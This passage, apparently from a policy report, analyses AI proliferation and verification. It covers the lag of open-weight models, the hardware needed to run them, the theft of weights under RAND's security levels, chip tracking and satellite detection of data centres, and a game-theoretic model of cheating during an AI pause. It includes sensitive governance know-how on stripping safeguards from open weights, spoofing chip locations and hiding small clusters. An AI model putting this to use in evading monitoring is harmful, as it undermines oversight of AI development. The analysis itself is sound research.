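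The two government institutes then tested Kimi K3's skill at cyberattacks together. CAISI (2026) reports that on the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best American models could use about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, and Kimi K3 could use none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so customers would not get the same help from them. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness comes from distillation. The safeguards may be part of the reason, because a developer can't copy skills that safeguards block in the public version of a model.

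The open models are still capable. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, while GLM-5.2, released about a month earlier, had reached step 11 on average. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Open models can be good enough for that work and still trail the best models at cyberattacks, so an actor can already download a capable programmer but not the best available cyberweapon.

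If a task requires a fixed level of capability, the lag between open and closed models only delays when open models can do it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that aim has little reason to care that a better closed model exists.

The lag of open models also depends on whether companies are willing to publish their weights. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves, and Alibaba has offered the strongest versions of its Qwen models only as an online service. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, the lag would grow by a month every month, even if Chinese research continued at full speed.

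### What it takes to run the file

A file of weights is useless until its holder can load it into the memory of enough chips. Memory usually determines the minimum number of chips, because most large open models are now "mixtures of experts", whose weights form many groups, only a few of which process each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may need different groups.

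Moonshot's Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters, so at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the file is about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight could just hold the weights but would have hardly any room left for the text the model was working on. Moonshot's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 H200s as the smallest workable unit. Storing each weight in 4 bits halves the requirement. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, lists eight H200s for a later version that Moonshot trained to work in that format.

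Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large and also uses 4-bit weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the file at 1,561 gigabytes and ran the model on 32 older H100s for a total of $64 an hour. The model was answering questions eleven minutes after the company started the software. A year at that price would cost about $560,000, which a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford.

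The number of chips needed to run thousands of copies depends on what counts as a copy. A thousand separate installations of Kimi K2, at 16 chips each, would need 16,000 H200s, about 1.5 percent of the computing power that Chinese companies legally own. But one installation can work on many requests at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3* describes a layout that handles 48 simultaneous sessions on 16 AMD chips. Ten thousand simultaneous sessions would need 209 such units, or about 3,300 chips. If each session had its own installation of eight chips, they would need 80,000 chips. The layout comes from a benchmark configuration, and longer or more demanding work would reduce the number of sessions per chip.

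Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The new American limit on remote access is about 750 H100s for each data centre. A frontier training run on that many chips would take decades, but they could hold 23 installations of Kimi K3. An export rule that stops a country from training a frontier model may therefore do little to stop it from using somebody else's. The rule would still limit how many sessions the country can run, which matters if it wants AI to do the work of a large research staff or to attack many targets at once.

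An actor that has a large model's weights but no chips to run them can rent chips, though the host could cut off access in a crisis, or use a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a good home computer match frontier models from at most a year earlier, so a small group without a data centre waits a few months longer for a given level of capability than one that can rent 32 H100s.

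### How much training is already done?

The usefulness of a set of weights depends on how much computation the holder must add to get the model it wants, compared with starting from nothing, much as the usefulness of a uranium stock depended on how much enrichment remained. The amount differed greatly in three published cases. In 2023 a Stanford team turned the smallest LLaMA model into Alpaca, which could follow instructions. DeepSeek trained V3 further to make R1, its reasoning model. Moonshot continued the main training of Kimi K2 on new data, including images, to make Kimi K2.5.

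| Starting weights | Result | Original training | Further training | Share of total already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | Alpaca | about 82,000 chip-hours | 24 chip-hours | 99.97% |
| DeepSeek V3 | R1 | 2.8 million chip-hours | 147,000 chip-hours | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 | 15.5 trillion tokens | about 15 trillion tokens | 51% |

The developers reported these figures themselves, and the last column is calculated from them. The Kimi case can be checked with a common rule of thumb that a training run takes about six operations per active weight per token. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active weights, so its 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Another 15 trillion tokens bring the total to 5.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Kimi K2.5.

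Changing how a model behaves takes very little computing. Teaching it to reason takes a few percent of the computing used in the original training run, and making it broadly more capable can take as much as the original. On 1,000 chips of the kind DeepSeek used, training R1 from V3 would take about six days. Training Kimi K2.5 from K2 would take 1,000 H100s about 12 weeks at 40 percent utilisation. These figures exclude failed experiments, which probably used more computing than the successful runs.

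In the first two cases, published or shared weights are much like uranium enriched to 20 or 60 percent. For a holder that wants a specialised version of an existing model, nearly all the computation has already been done. Safeguards that developers build into open weights have not survived determined modification, as AISI also warns.

The comparison with enriched uranium fails for a holder that wants to reach the frontier, because the computation used to train a model is a poor measure of what its weights are worth. Uranium enriched to 20 percent is always the same distance from weapons grade, and a stock's grade and size describe it almost completely. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 1 percent of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch calls its Grok figure speculative. By this measure, a holder of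 Kimi K2.5's weights has hardly started. Yet the two models' scores on Epoch's index are nearly equal, 148.2 for Kimi K2.5 and 147.4 for Grok 4, and Moonshot reached that level about six months after xAI.

Weights also tie their holder to one design. A developer can continue training only the model it has, at the size its makers chose, whereas a centrifuge plant can take partly enriched uranium from any source. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights as K2 and a different internal structure, so Moonshot could hardly have made it by training K2 for longer. An older model can still help train a new one by writing training examples and grading answers. This is again distillation, and a developer using published weights can do it without fraudulent accounts.

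### Stealing the strongest model

A thief with a closed developer's newest weights would immediately have the same model as the developer. But if open models remained about half a year behind, anyone could download one as good after about that time. A theft is therefore worth most to an actor that already has many chips and wants to match a rival now, in practice a state or a large company. A small group gains less and may not have the hardware to run the stolen model.

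*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, grades a developer's defences on five security levels, according to the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
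| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought a company would need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level. Anthropic's public commitments are closest to the third. When it tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not state programmes that specifically target the company or insiders with unusual skill or access. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year used RAND's levels. It recommended about the second level for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that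 could greatly speed up AI research. The companies set these targets themselves, and outsiders can rarely check whether they meet them. Neither company claimed to be safe from a determined effort by a leading state, the one attacker that could make full use of a stolen frontier model.

As of late 2026 there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of hackers stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The known leaks came through people who already had the weights. LLaMA leaked through Meta's programme for researchers. In January 2024 an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked it. In the best-known prosecution, American authorities charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, in 2024 with taking documents about the company's AI chips and data-centre software, not weights.

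The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, whereas a country that lost fissile material would find some missing from its inventory. A developer that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

The size of the weights file helps the defender somewhat, because a large file takes longer to copy. Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take about two weeks, leaving more time to detect it. Anthropic has used limits of this kind since 2025. They don't prevent distillation, which uses only the answers that the developer already sends to its customers.

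## Can outsiders find out who holds these assets?

Nuclear inspectors rely mostly on bookkeeping. A country that accepts IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear material, and each plant keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what is on hand. Inspectors check the accounts by weighing containers and taking small samples, in which a laboratory measures the plutonium or the share of uranium-235. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material. For each accounting period, the agency works out

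material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

which should come to zero, apart from errors of measurement.

The agency also aims to notice the loss of one significant quantity sooner when the material needs less work to become a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The agency relaxes some of these goals for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared work.

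Even nuclear accounting has limits. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure it only to within one percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The accounts also cover only what a country has declared, so the International Atomic Energy Agency also uses satellite images to check what governments report and to plan its visits.

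Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. An inspector can count them without measurement error, much as IAEA inspectors count finished fuel assemblies. But inspecting a chip doesn't show how it was used. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is evidence that somebody enriched it, whereas a chip is the same after a training run as before, and the trained model is a file that could be stored anywhere. Monitors therefore need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for at the time.

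No agreement gives anyone the right to find out who holds these assets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking into three groups. A government can use five of them on its own: satellite images, informants, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. Another three, inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, need the consent of the suspected country. The last two, which make chips report their location or use, need rules for chip makers.

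Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job differently, into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, watching chips that monitors already know about, and finding hidden ones. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first. They considered only technical feasibility, leaving out law, commerce and national sovereignty, any of which might stop a monitoring scheme sooner.

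### Following new chips

Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on the same few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. A monitor with access to these companies could register each chip when it is made and track it through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it.

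Memory makers' sales would also allow a check similar to nuclear material accounting. Each chip model carries a known amount of high-bandwidth memory, such as 80 gigabytes in an H100. If the makers sold much more than the declared chips contain, someone would have to explain where the rest went.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to work however small the facilities become, because it follows individual chips. In the worst case, governments could halt production at a handful of factories. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is impossible today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. If tracking worked, the search for hidden chips would be needed only once, when an agreement began, because no new chips could go missing after that.

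The scheme needs the consent of every government that has such a factory. TSMC's records wouldn't include chips that Huawei has made in China, and Huawei is now probably China's main source of AI computing. An outside monitor would need inspectors in Chinese factories to count those chips.

Today, outsiders have to piece together new sales from company accounts, export licences and leaks. Licences can mislead because approved chips may not have shipped. Records that a House committee chairman released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

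Smuggling causes the opposite error, because the chips arrive without a licence. The office of Senator Mike Rounds says that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. In May the Senate passed his bill to pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it.

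### Watching known chips

The simplest way to check a known data centre is to send inspectors. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, they would count the chips, look for signs of tampering, audit the security and install cameras, as inspectors have done for missiles under the START treaties. They could begin almost immediately with existing technology, but only if the host country let them in. MIRI is an American research institute that believes powerful AI, if built under present conditions, would most likely kill everyone, and it wants an international halt.

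Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, since most chips that run models can also train them. MIRI describes three checks. The data centre could keep logs of its work for auditors. The auditors could rerun part of that work on hardware that both sides trust and compare the results. Or they could infer the kind of work by measuring electricity use and network traffic from outside, because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange large amounts of data. The first two checks give stronger evidence, but they may expose the owner's code, weights or training data. The third exposes less but is easier to fool, and improvements in training methods could make the patterns less distinctive.

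Baker and colleagues (2025), whose plan is one of eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, would combine most of these checks with cameras and surprise inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this combination to be enough. But their argument depends on cutting the power, as a last resort, to any data centre that inspectors remain unsure about. That would prevent a violation without showing whether one had taken place, and it assumes a government willing to let foreigners switch off its data centres.

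Several servers at known places could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Beijing. The method gives only a maximum distance from each server, and a slow connection increases it.

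MIRI warns that current security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from making a chip report a false location. Location checks should therefore work best against a smuggler who resells a few servers, and worst against a state. They also don't identify the chip's user, who may be renting it from another country.

### The American bill on chip location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the American government the first to require such checks on exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence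 bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one when the report appeared on 4 December.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. But ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version did not force companies to add tracking technology or a remote off switch, and that existing security practices could count toward the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic on-site audits alone would satisfy that version, and that the department would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections, because otherwise the chips can be moved before the auditors come.

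The industry has given two accounts of whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

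Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

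Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, on the order of one percent of the world's stock. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that only the two newest generations of chip can prove their identity cryptographically. The H100 and H200 belong to an older generation. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no procedure or penalty for customers who refuse. The results go to Nvidia and are meant for American export inspectors, so other governments would see them only if Washington shared them.

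### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how much computing capacity could be hidden. Of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The other 4.5 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch counts as one group, and to smaller owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of these with more work, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

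The limit is not very reassuring, because a tenth of the untraced chips could complete one of the largest training runs of 2025 in five months, though probably nobody has gathered all of them in one place.

Outsiders also know less about where chips are than about who owns them. Epoch's separate catalogue of large AI data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15 percent of the world's chips, or about 3 million. So for at least 12 million chips, Epoch knows the owner but has no building in its catalogue. Epoch looked only for the largest sites, and a government that searched for smaller ones would locate more chips.

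Satellites can find a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment, which it needs because chips turn their electricity into heat. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water chillers, although the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out.

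The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The table combines these limits with the number of data centres an analyst would have to tell apart. The counts are estimates by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim from 2023, when there were fewer data centres than now.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Data centres of at least this power | Can satellites find it? |
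|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | no estimate | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | about 1,325 to 30,000 | Seldom |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | No |

The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one open-source analysis. The analysis does not show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

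Analysts who study images by eye usually look for larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities. On commercial images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, an analyst can make out the main halls, substations, rows of backup generators and cooling fans, and can follow construction from month to month. The chips are indoors, so the analyst can estimate a site's capacity only roughly and can't tell which chips it holds. The method is still a useful check on companies' announcements, which did not always match the images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's data centre in Memphis.

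The price of satellite images is not a major obstacle. The cheapest commercial images cost about $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over a country of a million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt, would cost around $15 million. Governments with their own satellites would pay less for each pass. Deciding which buildings in the images to examine more closely is harder.

Electricity records are an independent source of evidence, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. A steady 10 megawatts is obvious to the company that supplies it. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A 1-megawatt load could also belong to a large hospital. Foreign governments normally need espionage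 or the utility's help to see these records.

Customs data can show when a country imports many more chips than its known data centres need. Like electricity records, customs data work best for large quantities, since a few hundred extra chips would be hard to notice in the import figures of a country such as Malaysia.

All these limits are for owners who aren't trying to hide. If an owner is hiding a facility, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They consider this estimate very uncertain.

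### Where to draw the line

The smallest facility that monitors must find depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which limit the computation in a training run: Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), and an agreement drafted at MIRI by Scher and colleagues (2025).

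The first five columns below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, with the cluster sizes converted at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second per H100. The last two are calculated for an actor that takes six months, runs its chips at 40 percent utilisation and pays $2 per chip per hour.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Clusters licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | H100s needed to reach the ban in six months | Rent |
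|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 160,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 160,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | none | none | 1,600 | $14 million |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 16 H100s | none | 160 | $1.4 million |

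Few organisations can spend $1.4 billion on one training run, and a site drawing the 160 megawatts it would need is easy to see from space. Thousands of companies and universities could spend $1.4 million on a run. The 160 chips for that run would draw about as much power as a mid-sized office building, far too little for satellites or electricity records to pick out. To find these smaller runs, monitors would have to rely almost entirely on tracking chips and on informants.

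The number of sites to inspect also grows as the size threshold falls. An inspectorate would have to make one to four visits a day to see every data centre above 10 megawatts once a year, and 27 to 82 a day to see every one above 0.1 megawatts. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of separated plutonium within a month, and monthly visits to data centres would multiply those numbers by twelve.

Some proposals set lower limits because higher ones would allow capable models. Analysts estimate that a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have allowed every model trained in 2025. A ban at 10<sup>25</sup> would still have allowed Kimi K2.5, which took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and roughly matched xAI's much more expensive Grok 4. Of these three limits, only 10<sup>24</sup> would have stopped it.

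A limit meant to cover a fixed danger has to fall as training methods improve. Even if methods improved only threefold a year, an agreement that began with easily found 160-megawatt sites would, in a little over six years, have to cover 0.16-megawatt sites, which satellites can't find.

The MIRI proposal is the strictest of the four. MIRI has since added a second test for registration in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A cluster would also have to register if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The file for Kimi K3 is 1,561 gigabytes, so anyone who loaded the whole model into such memory would have to register, even if they used it only to answer questions.

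This would cover ordinary companies that never train a model. The MIRI limit of 16 H100s is about 1/47 of the 750 or so in the American rule on rented computing.

### People, rented computing and copied files

Staff are fairly visible as long as they publish. The Hoover Institution reconstructed DeepSeek's team from the author lists of its papers, and employment records and online profiles can add to such lists. A sudden stop in publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. The same inference would be weaker for AI, because leading American companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons.

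Outsiders are also better at describing a large workforce than at spotting a small team. Thirty people, about the size of DeepSeek's inner group, could change jobs without anyone outside noticing a pattern. Even with a list of employees, it usually takes an insider to learn what they are working on. Smaller facilities are also harder to monitor this way because they employ fewer people who could talk. Since an employer may prevent staff from contacting a monitor, Wasil and colleagues suggest that monitors regularly interview employees in person. Only two of the eight proposals, both written largely by Scher, would monitor where researchers work.

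Renting computing leaves better records than owning chips, but the cloud provider holds those records, and governments seldom see them unless a law requires the provider to report. Only two of the eight proposals would require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The disclosures would give a much better count of the chips in Malaysia but would not show who rents them. Anyone can rent 160 chips for six months for the price of a modest office refurbishment, and to the provider the rental would look like an ordinary business purchase.

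Investigating a suspected company can also take a long time. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company that allegedly helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. The case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after newspapers had reported on the case for weeks.

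Weights are the hardest of these assets to monitor. If a developer publishes a model, the hosting site can count downloads but not holders, because one person may download the file ten times and another may pass copies to a hundred colleagues. If someone steals a closed model, the inventory checks used to detect missing nuclear material would not help, because the original stays where it was. The copy has no physical signature and, even for a model as large as Kimi K3, fits on a single hard disk.

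Outsiders might detect the use of the weights file. Kimi K3 runs on 32 H100s, which draw about 32 kilowatts, a third of the power of the smallest facility in the table of detection limits. If the holder sells access to the model, others can compare its answers with the original's and may recognise it, but they can't do this if the holder only uses it privately.

MIRI thinks governments might be able to monitor every copy of a model if its developer could keep the weights in a few data centres, safe from theft. It is already too late to do this for any open-weight model, because the weights are public.

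## How much warning would a breakout give?

Finding a hidden data centre is useful only if the other side still has time to act. A 1989 US government paper on verifying the START treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same test to AI. If one country secretly breaks an agreement, the other must be able to notice and respond before the cheating country catches up.

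A breakout must be detected within the time the cheat needs to catch up, minus the time the response takes. Iran's breakout time in 2025 was probably less than a week, so monthly inspections would usually have come too late. There is no comparable official estimate for AI, so the best available guide is a model of a breakout.

### Why a six-month lead could last a year

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to stop making their AI models more capable. The follower secretly continues. Each month, its own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, to its capability, and absorbing the leader's ideas closes a share, *d*, of the remaining gap, *G*.

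While the leader keeps moving, it supplies new ideas and the follower can keep pace. Once the leader halts, the follower works through the ideas that already exist, and fewer are left each month. The gap shrinks by *a* + *d* × *G* a month, so the follower draws level after

catch-up time = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *d* × *G*/*a*)

If a leader is six months ahead and that gap is set at 100 points, a follower that keeps pace covers 100 points every six months, or 16.7 a month. If 13.3 of those come from absorbing the leader's ideas and 3.4 from the follower's own research, *d* is 13.3 percent a month and the formula gives 12 months.

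| Months since the leader halted | Gap left | Points gained per month by absorbing | Points gained per month by own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Without absorption, a follower that had been keeping pace would close the whole gap in six months, because its own research doesn't fade.

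The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however, and the split between absorption and research depends on it. Both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. It proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year, and Gan chose *a* and *d* to match. With the same catch-up time, an eight-month lead would imply that the follower gets 58 percent of its progress from the leader, and a four-month lead would imply 94 percent. Nobody has measured this share directly. The six-month lead is in line with the lags that testers have found for Chinese open-weight models.

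### Chips keep accumulating during a pause

A pause stops the leader's models from improving, but it doesn't stop data centre construction unless the agreement also limits chips. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power, so working twice as fast takes four times the chips. The follower's own research would therefore run twice as fast after a year of pause and four times as fast after two.

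Doubling *a* in the formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, and quadrupling it cuts it to about 5.1. Gan's full version, in which better models also speed up research, gives a catch-up time of 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The catch-up time does not halve each year because absorption doesn't speed up with more chips.

The leader's advantage stays the same throughout this period, so an outsider comparing the two countries' models would see no change, even though the warning the leader could count on had fallen by more than half. A rule that inspectors must find cheating within a year would be just adequate at the start. If the follower began to cheat after 12 months and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would already be ahead. An AI agreement would therefore need detection goals that tighten over time,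 even if everyone complied.

The window is much shorter between similar countries. A follower with the leader's computing power, still six months behind, would catch up 4.4 months from the start of the pause, even if it absorbed nothing. It would be repeating work the leader did six months earlier, with more chips than the leader had then. A year into the pause, it would need only 2.4 months.

### How much monitoring would both sides accept?

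More monitoring raises the chance of finding a cheat in time. It also costs money, and a country will not join an agreement that costs more than it gains. Gan puts numbers on both limits by giving each country a score for every outcome:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond
- 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats

These scores combine invented values for survival, control over the outcome, development costs and the risk of catastrophe, which he sets at 10 percent if both pause and 40 percent if both race.

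A country that cheats and is found out in time ends up in the race, with a score of 1.0. If it has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it, its average score is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement. Monitoring therefore deters cheating if it has at least a 32 percent chance of catching it before the window closes. That requires a chance of about 3.2 percent each month if the window is 12 months, or 6.7 percent if it is 5.74 months.

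The cost of monitoring sets the other limit. In Gan's units, each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, and monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly chance of detection. Neither will therefore pay for more than about a 5.6 percent chance of detection a month. At that level, monitoring deters only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Monthly chance of detection needed | Gain left after paying for it |
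|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | −0.30 |

The two limits cross at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would be better off without the agreement than paying for enough inspectors. With equal computing power, deterrence would take about 8.7 percent a month from the first day, so the agreement could not start unless monitoring were much cheaper.

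Deterrence in this sense makes cheating not worth the risk, but it is weak protection, because a government that cheats anyway still succeeds about two times in three. With the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, a breakout on the first day still has an even chance of success. A government that fears its rival is irrational, or values victory more than Gan assumes, would want far better odds and could not get them with that much monitoring.

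### How far to trust month 18.9

Gan doesn't offer the date as a forecast, and small changes to his inputs move it a long way.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
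| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's own breakout also gets faster as chips accumulate | 12.4 |

The scores Gan gives to survival and control are the weakest inputs, and he writes that no evidence guides them. The physical inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project or his own assumptions, with no independent estimates to check them against. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Gan is the sole author of this working paper. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output himself.

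The follower in the main example does as much research as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would support. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies own about 7 percent as much computing power as American ones, not counting smuggled or rented chips. In Gan's model, a follower with about that share would catch up in 9.1 months instead of 12, and the agreement would hold only until month 8. The comparison is rough because it ignores differences in skill and in how much of each fleet does research, but it suggests that the main example overstates how long catching up would take if the two countries are the United States and China.

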